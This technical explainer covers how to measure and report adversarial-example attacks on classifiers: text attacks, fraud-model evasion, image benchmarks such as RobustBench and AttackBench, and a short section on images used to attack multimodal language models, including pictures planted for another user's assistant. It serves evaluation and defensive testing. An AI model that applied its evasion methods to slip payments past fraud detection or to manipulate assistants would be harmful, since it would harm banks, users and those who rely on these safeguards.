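The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when the lists have the same proportions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that one widely used encoder has a correlation of 0.78 on a standard similarity benchmark, so individual scores can be quite inaccurate.

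Preserving the meaning doesn't always preserve the label either. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### Goal functions and constraints in TextAttack

TextAttack, a Python framework for attacks on language models, separates success from closeness much as the earlier sections recommend. A *goal function* checks the model's output for the candidate, for instance whether the label has changed. *Constraints* compare the candidate with the original. A candidate counts as an adversarial example only if it passes both:

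$$G(f, x') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C_1(x, x') = \dots = C_n(x, x') = 1$$

Here $G$ is the goal function, $f$ is the model, and each $C_i$ is a constraint that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A similarity score becomes a constraint once the tester sets a threshold. Every constraint takes both the original and the altered text, so the tester doesn't have to redirect a scorer from the output to the input.

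Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four groups and illustrate each with the same line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Meaning | "a winter's day" |
| Grammar | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap in characters | "a 5umm3r's day" |
| No suspicion | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Few attackers need all four. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs the essay to be grammatical, but a person sharing an illegal PDF doesn't need to hide the alterations, because the readers know about them and only want the content.

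### Success rates after tightening the constraints

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with supposed synonyms until the classifier's label changes. In one film review, it turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The label switched from positive to negative, which was reasonable because the new wording is negative.

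Human raters scored whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They were not asked whether the two texts were "similar", because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, closest to "not sure". In half of its examples, an automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

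They then used further human ratings to choose stricter thresholds. They raised the minimum cosine similarity for swapped words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9, and set the minimum for whole sentences at 0.98. The grammar checker also rejected any candidate with new errors. The search procedure stayed the same.

| Dataset | Meaning preserved, before | After | Attack success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
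| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of TextFooler's original success clearly depended on loose constraints. The threshold for swapped words mattered most: on the single sentences, dropping it raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while dropping the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. The success rate after tightening still can't be read as the share of TextFooler's original successes that people accepted, because strict thresholds also reject some harmless rewordings, and a few rewordings may change the meaning even when the average rating is 4.

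The changes also became harder to spot. People shown a shuffled mix of real and altered sentences identified 69.2% correctly before the tightening and 58.8% afterward. Guessing would give 50%.

Separating the search from the constraints also showed that TextFooler's apparent advantage over an older attack came from its looser constraints. The older attack uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates promising candidates. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher, but under the same strict constraints the genetic search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), although it needed about 160 times as many queries.

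#### Other attacks on text

Other ways of altering text do better than those rates suggest. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) had online workers label 100 altered film reviews and their originals, and the workers' accuracy was only 2% lower on the altered ones. The workers also rated how similar identical pairs were, which gives a baseline for the other ratings. The baseline matters most for long reviews, where people have trouble telling whether two texts are identical.

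*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people choose the replacement words. When they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural, 49% of their altered texts fooled the classifier. That is far above the tightened TextFooler rates, though the studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

Language models can also write the changes. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), human judges and GPT-4 each picked the language model's version as the most natural more than half the time, ahead of those from TextFooler and BAE, another word-replacement attack. The low rates in the table therefore show the limits of swapping synonyms, but are much weaker evidence of how well a classifier would withstand a good paraphrase.

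### Distances in a fraud model

Dreadnode describes a fraudulent card payment that a bank's model scores at 0.92 and blocks. The attacker slightly changes the amount, time of day and merchant category, and the score falls to 0.11. The findings table reports L2 distance for this kind of data.

Suppose the original payment is $900 at 14:00. Raw L2 adds the squared difference in dollars to the squared difference in hours. Standardised L2 first divides each difference by that column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Here the standard deviations are $200 and 5 hours.

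| Candidate | Raw L2, in dollars | Raw L2, in cents | Standardised L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $860 at 14:00 | 40 | 4,000 | 0.20 |
| $900 at 03:00 | 11 | 11 | 2.20 |
| $860 at 03:00 | 41.5 | 4,000 | 2.21 |

Under raw L2, moving a payment from the afternoon to the middle of the night counts about as much as changing the price by $11. Expressing the price in cents instead of dollars makes the time almost irrelevant. Standardising the features removes the effect of the units and reverses the order of the first two candidates.

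The standard deviations should come from a fixed reference set, usually the training data, so that distances from different tests are comparable. Payment amounts often include a few huge purchases, which can inflate the standard deviation so much that ordinary changes look tiny. Taking the logarithm of the amount first reduces this problem.

Hours and categories need their own rules. Subtracting 1:00 from 23:00 gives 22 hours, but the two times are only 2 hours apart on the clock. Merchant categories can't move "by a hair", as Dreadnode puts it, because a shop is either a jeweller or a grocer. If the data stores them as codes 12 and 57, the difference of 45 means nothing. A simple solution counts any change of category as 1:

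```python
def fraud_distance(original, candidate):
    amount = (candidate["amount"] - original["amount"]) / 200
    gap = abs(candidate["hour"] - original["hour"])
    hour = min(gap, 24 - gap) / 5
    category = int(candidate["category"] != original["category"])
    return (amount ** 2 + hour ** 2 + category ** 2) ** 0.5
```

This function counts a new category as equal to a change of $200 or 5 hours. Choosing these weights requires a judgement about the attack that no formula can supply. If switching merchants is easy for the attacker and waiting until night is not, the weights should reflect that difference.

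#### Rows that cannot occur

A fraudster can choose the amount and time of a transaction, but not the age of the victim's account. The search should keep columns the attacker can't control fixed, because changing them can produce a low distance for an attack nobody can carry out.

Other columns are calculated from the ones the attacker controls. Suppose the model also uses the ratio of the amount to the customer's average payment, which is $100. At $900 this ratio is 9.0, and at $860 it must be 8.6. A search that treats every column as independent might try $860 with a ratio of 9.0. No real payment can produce that row, but the model will still return a score for it.

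*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are even less practical against systems that detect intrusions in network traffic, because the input columns are strongly correlated and constrained. For example, the average packet size must equal the number of bytes divided by the number of packets.

Dreadnode's guide to attacks on conventional classifiers describes no setting for locking columns. A tester can put a small function in front of the model to restore the fixed columns and recalculate the dependent ones. The results then give the distance to the row the search proposed, so the tester has to measure the distance to the corrected row separately. Measuring only the values the attacker chooses, as `fraud_distance` does, also avoids counting the $40 reduction twice, once in the amount and again in the ratio.

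Keeping an altered image close to the original helps ensure that its true label stays the same. Fraud detection does not need a distance limit for this purpose, because whether a payment is fraudulent depends on who made it, not on the amount. But an attacker who has to cut a payment from $900 to $5 to get it approved gains very little, so the amount that still gets through may be a more useful measure for a bank than any distance.

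### Attackers who have no reason to stay close

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask which real attackers would have to keep their changes invisible. They looked for a product, service or system where the standard threat model, a small change to a given input, made sense. They sort attackers by what they must preserve:

| The attacker must preserve | Example |
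|---|---|
| Everything a person can see | No compelling case found |
| The content of a particular input | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| The appearance of a genuine input | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera and passes the guards |
| A payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

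In the boxing example, the viewers want the attacker to succeed and will put up with cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. Spammers often make the whole image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

Researchers often justify studying small perturbations with the example of a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over without knowing any machine learning. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable change may help an attacker avoid blame or continue an attack for longer, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change can still make a visible one.

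In a *test set attack*, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model errs on 5% of inputs, this takes 20 tries on average. Adversarial-example tests exclude inputs the model already gets wrong, but a real attacker can use them. Some defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on ordinary inputs and so make this attack easier.

A larger distance budget would not solve the problem. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, and the classifier failed every time. A budget large enough to include these altered images would also have included images of other digits. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also made the classifier fail, after a median of 6 queries.

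### What a small distance can still prove

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) agree that the small-distance threat model is highly limited and doesn't match real threats well, but they defend it because it is precise enough to measure. They also argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, though resisting small changes doesn't imply resisting anything else. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise call robustness within a small distance necessary but not sufficient.

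The argument works because an attacker with more freedom can usually still make the small change. It is convincing for image files, where the attacker controls every pixel, but weaker for the fraud model, where the nearest misclassified row may not match any possible payment. The tester should therefore confirm that the attacker could have made the change before treating a small distance as a security problem.

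Adversarial testing can also be worthwhile when no attacker is expected. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of studying a self-driving car's worst-case behaviour even if nobody is likely to try to crash it. Carlini and colleagues explain that random testing can't replace a search for the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

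The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers, and in the first he adds that research on small perturbations may later help with security. The remaining dispute is over how much accuracy a defence should give up for robustness. If a defence lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 27 on attacked ones, it breaks even when 3/(3 + 27), or 10%, of inputs are attacks. For one published defence, Gilmer and colleagues report a break-even point of 7.1%, assuming that attackers use the threat model in the test, but few systems face that many attacks of one kind.

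### What real attackers have been doing

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company gave them data from a working phishing detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

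They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit, and the winners were the last. Ranking attacks by queries alone therefore ignores the attacker's working time, which may cost more than the queries. Only 3 of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning in their survey gave a cost in money.

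This evidence shows what attackers have chosen to do, but it is incomplete. An incident database can't include an evasion that nobody noticed. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their title also concerns gradients, not distance. An attacker can guess a few small changes without computing gradients, and a distance score would still describe the result.

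### Attacks without a pixel budget

Some recent image attacks drop the limit on pixel changes and try to produce pictures that look natural. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2026) steers a diffusion model towards a picture of one class that the target model assigns to another. In one illustration, its picture has an L-infinity distance of 0.333, or 85 levels, while the five attacks with pixel limits shown beside it have distances of 16 to 48 levels.

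In place of a budget, they report success rates and four image-quality scores. SSIM and LPIPS compare each picture with its original, as does PSNR, the *peak signal-to-noise ratio*. PSNR is the RMS change on a logarithmic scale, with higher values for smaller changes:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}$$

The fourth score, FID or *Fréchet Inception Distance*, compares two collections of pictures by the statistics of the features a neural network extracts from them. The table gives some results on ImageNet, with PSNR converted back to an approximate RMS change. A lower value is better in every column except PSNR.

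| Attack | PSNR | RMS, in levels | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, which changes colours | 15.0 | 45 | 0.355 | 70.9 |
| PGD, a standard gradient attack | 23.9 | 16 | 0.276 | 72.7 |
| AdvDiffuser, an earlier diffusion attack | 30.1 | 8 | 0.137 | 45.4 |
| ScoreAdv | 30.8 | 7 | 0.124 | 44.9 |

ScoreAdv has no pixel budget, yet its average change is less than half of PGD's. Its large L-infinity distance only means that at least one value changed a lot. The label "unrestricted" describes only the rules of the search, so we can't infer the size of the change from it.

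None of these scores measures whether a picture still shows the right thing. FID is particularly weak here, because a collection could still score well if realistic apples replaced some of the cats. ScoreAdv can also generate a picture from a class name alone. With no original to compare against, only FID can be used, and the "correct" label is just the class that the generator was meant to draw, so people need to check these labels even more than those of slightly altered photographs.

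In *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, Wang and Cullina start from a real photograph and can observe only whether the target's label is wrong. They report success, queries, running time, FID and LPIPS, and add L2 distance to compare their method with the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Once they find an edit that changes the label, they look for nearby versions with a smaller L2 distance to the original and keep those that still fool the target, but they set no maximum distance.

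### Images given to multimodal language models

A *multimodal* language model accepts pictures as well as text and replies in free text. If the model's task is to say what a photograph shows, a distance limit serves the same purpose as for a classifier.

Attacks that aim for harmful replies are different. Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers adopted distance limits because the correct answer depended on the input. A model should never give a harmful reply, whatever the input, so there is no original label to preserve. They report that researchers who attack language models almost always leave the input unlimited. A pixel limit of 8/255, common for image classifiers, therefore needs its own justification here, which depends on who would look at the picture:

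| Situation | Who sees the picture | What a limit could represent |
|---|---|---|
| A user uploads a picture to get a forbidden answer | The attacker | Nothing about visibility |
| An outsider plants a picture that someone else's assistant will read | Perhaps the user, without an original | Whether the picture looks genuine |
| An outsider alters a picture that the model has to describe | Perhaps the user, who relies on the description | Whether the content is the same |

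In the first situation, testers can still use a small budget as a common standard for comparing two models, but the report shouldn't call the result "stealthy". Without the limit, the tester also has no simple rule for what counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues point out that asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text without revealing a new weakness.

### Choosing a measure

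1. **Who sees the input?** If nobody does, leave out claims about visibility and record whether the input still does its job for the attacker, such as delivering an advert or moving money. If people do see it, test the result on people like them.
2. **What do they compare it with?** If they have the original, use a distance suited to the data and a side-by-side test. If they have only a general idea of what such inputs look like, ask whether the candidate seems genuine.
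3. **What can the attacker alter?** For pixels in a file, L2 or L-infinity is a reasonable start. For text, count edits and check the meaning separately. For tables, measure only the columns that the attacker controls, on comparable scales, and reject impossible rows. If the attacker can create the whole input, there is no original and a distance score doesn't apply.

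## Reporting and judging results

A test set gives one result per image, and the report has to reduce these to a few numbers. The usual mistake is to average the distance over the successful attacks only. Suppose two attacks try to change the classifier's label on the same ten images:

| | Six easier images | Four harder images | Mean over successes | Median, with failures as infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
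| Attack 1 | 1.0 each | 6.0 each | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Attack 2 | 1.5 each | Failed | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Attack 2 is worse on every image. It needs a larger change on the easier images and fails on the harder ones, yet its mean distance is half that of Attack 1. This happens because Attack 1's four hard successes raise its mean, while Attack 2's four failures are left out of its mean. A tester could make Attack 1 look better by stopping it at a distance of 2, which would turn its hard successes into failures and cut its mean from 3.0 to 1.0.

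If the two rows showed the same attack on two classifiers, the second classifier would be more robust on every image, but its lower mean would make it look less robust.

Some attack software returns the original image unchanged when it fails. If the tester's code then records a distance of zero, Attack 2's mean distance over all ten images is 0.9, which makes the attack look even better.

### Success rate, curve and median

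Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, count a success only if the label is wrong *and* the distance is within the budget. The success rate at a budget $\varepsilon$ is then

$$\text{success rate}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{images with a wrong label at a distance of at most } \varepsilon}{\text{all images attacked}}$$

Failures stay in the denominator, so an attack gains nothing by giving up. But the result depends heavily on the budget:

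| Budget | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 5.0 | 60% | 60% |
| 6.0 | 100% | 60% |

The attacks would look equal in a report that gave only the success rate at a budget of 2. Plotting the success rate against the budget shows that Attack 1's rate is higher than Attack 2's at some budgets and never lower.

For attacks that minimise distance, such as HopSkipJump, the tester can draw the whole curve from one run per image by sorting the distances. This doesn't work for Square Attack, which uses its full budget almost from the start. The tester can learn little from a run with a budget of 6 about whether a budget of 2 would have been enough, and so has to repeat the attack at each budget.

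The median summarises the curve in one number. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks, describes it as the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. This is true only if failures stay in the list and rank above every success, so their distances are counted as infinite. If fewer than half of the attacks succeed, the median is infinite, and the report should give the success rate instead of a median over the successes.

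The median also doesn't show how often an attack fails. Attack 1's median would still be 1.0 if the attack had failed on all four harder images, so the success rate needs to be reported with it.

Ten images can illustrate the arithmetic, but they are too few to measure a classifier. If an attack succeeds on 6 of 10 randomly chosen images, the rate for all such images could be from 26% to 88%, at 95% confidence. With 600 successes out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 57% and 63%. Comparing two attacks image by image takes fewer images. If both attacks were equally likely to find the closer candidate on each image, the same attack would find it on all ten only about once in 500 tests.

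### Counting queries

Query counts have the same problem. Suppose Attack 1 uses 200 queries on each easier image and 4,000 on each harder one. Attack 2 uses 300 on each easier image and fails on each harder one after 5,000.

| | Mean over successes | Total queries | Total queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1,720 | 17,200 | 1,720 |
| Attack 2 | 300 | 21,800 | 3,633 |

The last column includes the queries that Attack 2 wasted, since an attacker would have to make those too. The report should also state the query limit, because it determines how many queries each failure uses and often whether an attack fails at all.

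### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

The distance of a successful attack is only an *upper bound* on the smallest adversarial distance. The bound holds no matter how crude the attack was, as long as the saved file still fools the classifier and people still give it the original label.

A failed attack gives no bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Attack 2 failed on four images where Attack 1 succeeded, so someone who ran only Attack 2 might have wrongly called the classifier robust on them.

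The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. The measured success rate at a given budget is at most that of a perfect attack, and the measured median distance is at least as large. Results from attacks can therefore overestimate a classifier's robustness but not underestimate it.

A *certified* result is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer for a given image, so it gives a *lower bound* on the smallest adversarial distance. One small network listed by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, has both certified and attack results. The proof covers 32.24% of the test images, and attacks leave 32.64% correctly labelled, so the true share that no attack within the budget can defeat is between those two figures. The trade-off is low accuracy, as the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. A certificate also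 can't show that the original label is still right after the image is changed, as the hand-altered digits in the section on human checks demonstrated.

### RobustBench: one norm and one budget

RobustBench makes classifiers comparable by fixing the threat model. For the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, it uses untargeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and has a separate ranking for an L2 budget of 0.5. These budgets are not equivalent, because changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

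The standard test is AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, also invite *adaptive* attacks, which a researcher designs for one particular defence, especially where AutoAttack may overestimate robustness. The ranking therefore has a column for the best known result, meaning the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced. These are some of the L-infinity entries from a copy of the table dated April 2026:

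| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Under AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse, an added defence | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| A neural ODE defence from 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| A "k-winners-take-all" defence from 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
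| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two rightmost columns show how much a better search can matter. MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but an attack adapted to it puts it second. The neural ODE defence, which was built on an existing network, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy when researchers added adversarial examples made on that network. Repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts and adding one more gradient attack removed more than half of the accuracy that the k-winners-take-all defence had kept under AutoAttack.

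An entry with the same number in both columns is not necessarily safer. It may only mean that nobody has submitted a better attack.

The best results have improved slowly. In RobustBench's table, the highest L-infinity accuracy under attack was 65.87% in 2020 and 73.71% in 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the leading network's accuracy under attack is only 42.66%.

These accuracies use all test images as the denominator, including those the classifier gets wrong before any attack. For the leading network, 26.3% of the images are wrong under attack, but 6.3% were already wrong. The attack caused the other 20.0 percentage points, which is 21.3% of the images the network had labelled correctly. A report can use either figure if it names the denominator. As noted earlier, many of the successful attacks on this network may have changed the correct label, and this applies to both figures.

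A fixed budget also needs a justification other than convention. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness? (2021)* argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that even simple detection programs catch nearly all of the altered images. These programs inspect pixel statistics, so their detections don't show that a person would see the changes. But if the system under test has such a detector, success measured without it is weak evidence that the attack would work on that system.

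### AttackBench: comparing the attacks themselves

RobustBench ranks classifiers using a fixed attack, while AttackBench ranks attacks using a fixed set of classifiers. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the network's output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient and aren't available to a black-box attacker. AttackBench records the closest adversarial example found during the run, whereas many libraries return the last one.

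To score an attack, AttackBench first combines all of them into an imaginary best attack by taking the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. It then plots the network's accuracy against the budget and measures the area under this curve, up to the budget $\varepsilon_0$ at which the combined attack has fooled the network on every image. A smaller area means a better attack. If $\rho$ is the accuracy without attack, $A$ the area for the attack being scored and $A^*$ the area for the combined attack, the *optimality* is

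$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

In the ten-image example, the combined attack is the same as Attack 1, $\varepsilon_0$ is 6.0 and $\rho$ is 1. Attack 1 leaves accuracy at 100% up to a budget of 1.0 and at 40% from there to 6.0, so its area is $1 + 0.4 \times 5 = 3.0$. Attack 2's area is $1.5 + 0.4 \times 4.5 = 3.3$. Attack 1 therefore scores 100%, and Attack 2 scores $(6 - 3.3)/(6 - 3) = 90\%$.

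The areas are also mean distances over all ten images, with each failure counted as 6.0. Counting failures this way makes the mean usable, because it correctly ranks Attack 2 as worse. But an optimality of 90% is too generous for an attack that failed on four of the ten images. A failure counts the same as a success at a distance of 6.0, so optimality should be reported with the success rate, as AttackBench does.

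Two versions of an attack can also have similar success rates but change images by very different amounts. On CIFAR-10 with L1 distance, the original version of APGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, had a 100% success rate and an optimality of 90.9%. The version in the ART library succeeded on 98.8% of images, but its optimality was only about 26%. Both success rates are for an unlimited budget for changing the image, which makes success easy, so they don't show that ART's version needed much larger changes. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of restarting the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the passes before the search could try smaller budgets.

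An unlimited budget is still useful for finding faults. With no limit on distance, an attacker can replace the whole picture, so a working attack should succeed almost every time. Foolbox's version of the BB attack succeeded only 38% of the time under L1. A rate that low is more likely to reflect a problem with the software or the cap on passes than the strength of the classifier. Several libraries also had bugs that made attacks crash. Leaving out the crashed runs inflates the success rate, so testers should either fix the bug and rerun the attack or count the crash as a failure.

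AttackBench doesn't cover HopSkipJump, SimBA or other attacks that work without gradients, so a black-box tester can't use its ranking to choose among them. The tester can still apply its method by running two or three different attacks and keeping the closest successful adversarial example for each image. No attack in AttackBench reached an optimality of 100%, which suggests that even the strongest one misses some closer examples.

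### Common faults in black-box comparisons

Black-box attacks differ in what the attacker knows as well as in how they search. Suya and colleagues found that researchers often compare a new attack with an older one in which the attacker had less information, then credit the improvement to the new method.

Suya and colleagues tested this on an attack called ODS-RGF. It uses *surrogate models*, which are classifiers the attacker already has and hopes are similar to the target. ODS-RGF's designers had compared it with Square Attack, which used no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could think of. They made adversarial examples on the surrogates, sent those to the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images for which those examples failed.

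| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after trying the surrogates | 100% | 117 |

In the original comparison, ODS-RGF nearly halves the number of queries, but it needs more than ten times as many as a competing attack that has the same information.

More information from the target doesn't guarantee a better attack. When the target returned its top label with a confidence value, an attack that ignored the confidence mostly did better than two that used it. A tester who can see confidence values should therefore also try a label-only attack.

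Stopping every attack after the same number of steps causes a different problem, because a step takes more computation in some attacks than in others. Suya and colleagues studied *transfer attacks*, which do all their searching on surrogate models before sending anything to the target. After the customary 40 steps, MIDI-FGSM had a success rate below 20%. With more steps, it reached nearly 80% in less time than a slower attack took to run 40. They recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off and comparing them by a measure of computation, such as running time.

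Untargeted attacks on undefended classifiers almost always succeed when the budget is large, so these tests hide differences between attacks. Targeted attacks, defended classifiers and smaller budgets show the differences better. In one of Suya and colleagues' tests, halving the budget to 8/255 brought success rates below 60%.

### A checklist for the report

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a distance and shows which of these items Dreadnode includes in its description of an evasion finding.

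| Item | What to record | In a Dreadnode evasion finding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The image, its true label and the classifier's answer before the attack | The image and its original class, without saying whether that is the true label or the classifier's answer |
| Norm | L0, L2, L-infinity or another formula | Yes |
| Pixel scale | The range of the values and how many there are | Not listed |
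| Point of measurement | Whether the distance is for the search's candidate, the saved file or the image after the target's processing | Not listed |
| Budget | The largest distance allowed, and why | Not listed |
| Success rule | Any wrong label or a chosen one, and whether people still give the original label | Whether the label changed |
| Attacker | What the attacker can see, which attack, its version and its settings | No settings listed |
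| Queries | The number used, the limit, and whether failures count | The number used, and a curve of distance against queries |
| Failures | How many images the attack tried and how many it failed on | A verdict for one input |
| Saved images | Both files, in the format the attacker would submit | Both images side by side |

The missing pixel scale is the easiest gap to fix and does the most damage, as Dreadnode's "L2 3.18" showed earlier.

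The missing budget matters most when testers decide whether they are exposed. Dreadnode tells them they are if the label flips "at a tiny perturbation distance and a low query count", but gives no number for either. Testers should set both limits before the run, because once they have seen the results they may be tempted to choose a budget just above or just below the measured distance.

Dreadnode also counts the model as having "held" if changing the label takes a visibly corrupted input or more queries than the rate limit allows. But the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest distance that would change the label, and it may be large because the search was poor or stopped early. Similarly, a different attack may need fewer queries. In Suya and colleagues' test, Square Attack needed 2,317 queries per image on average, but the version that tried surrogates first needed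 117. A limit of 1,000 would stop a typical run of the former but not the latter. It is therefore safer to conclude that an attack failed within 1,000 queries than that the model held.

To get from single findings to a result for the test set, the tester should choose the originals at random before the attack starts, drop those that the classifier already mislabels, and run the attack on all the others. If `results` holds one result per original, including the failures, the summary takes three lines:

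```python
import numpy as np

d = np.array([r.distance_value if r.success else np.inf for r in results])
success_rate = (d <= budget).mean()
median = np.sort(d)[(len(d) - 1) // 2]   # infinite if fewer than half succeeded
```

The last line avoids `np.median` because, with an even number of images, that function averages the two middle distances. If exactly five of ten attacks succeed, it averages the fifth distance with infinity and returns infinity, although half of the attacks succeeded at a finite distance.

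For Attack 1, a short report could read as follows, if the ten images were full-size photographs:

> We ran the attack on ten randomly chosen colour photographs (224 × 224 pixels) that the classifier labelled correctly. Any wrong label counted as a success. We set an L2 budget of 2.0 on the 0–1 scale because viewers in an earlier side-by-side test could not reliably detect changes of that size. We measured results on the saved PNG files, and six of the ten attacks succeeded within the budget. Without a budget, all ten succeeded, at a median distance of 1.0 and a largest distance of 6.0. The attack used 17,200 queries in total, with a limit of 5,000 per image. Ten viewers per picture confirmed that the original labels still applied.
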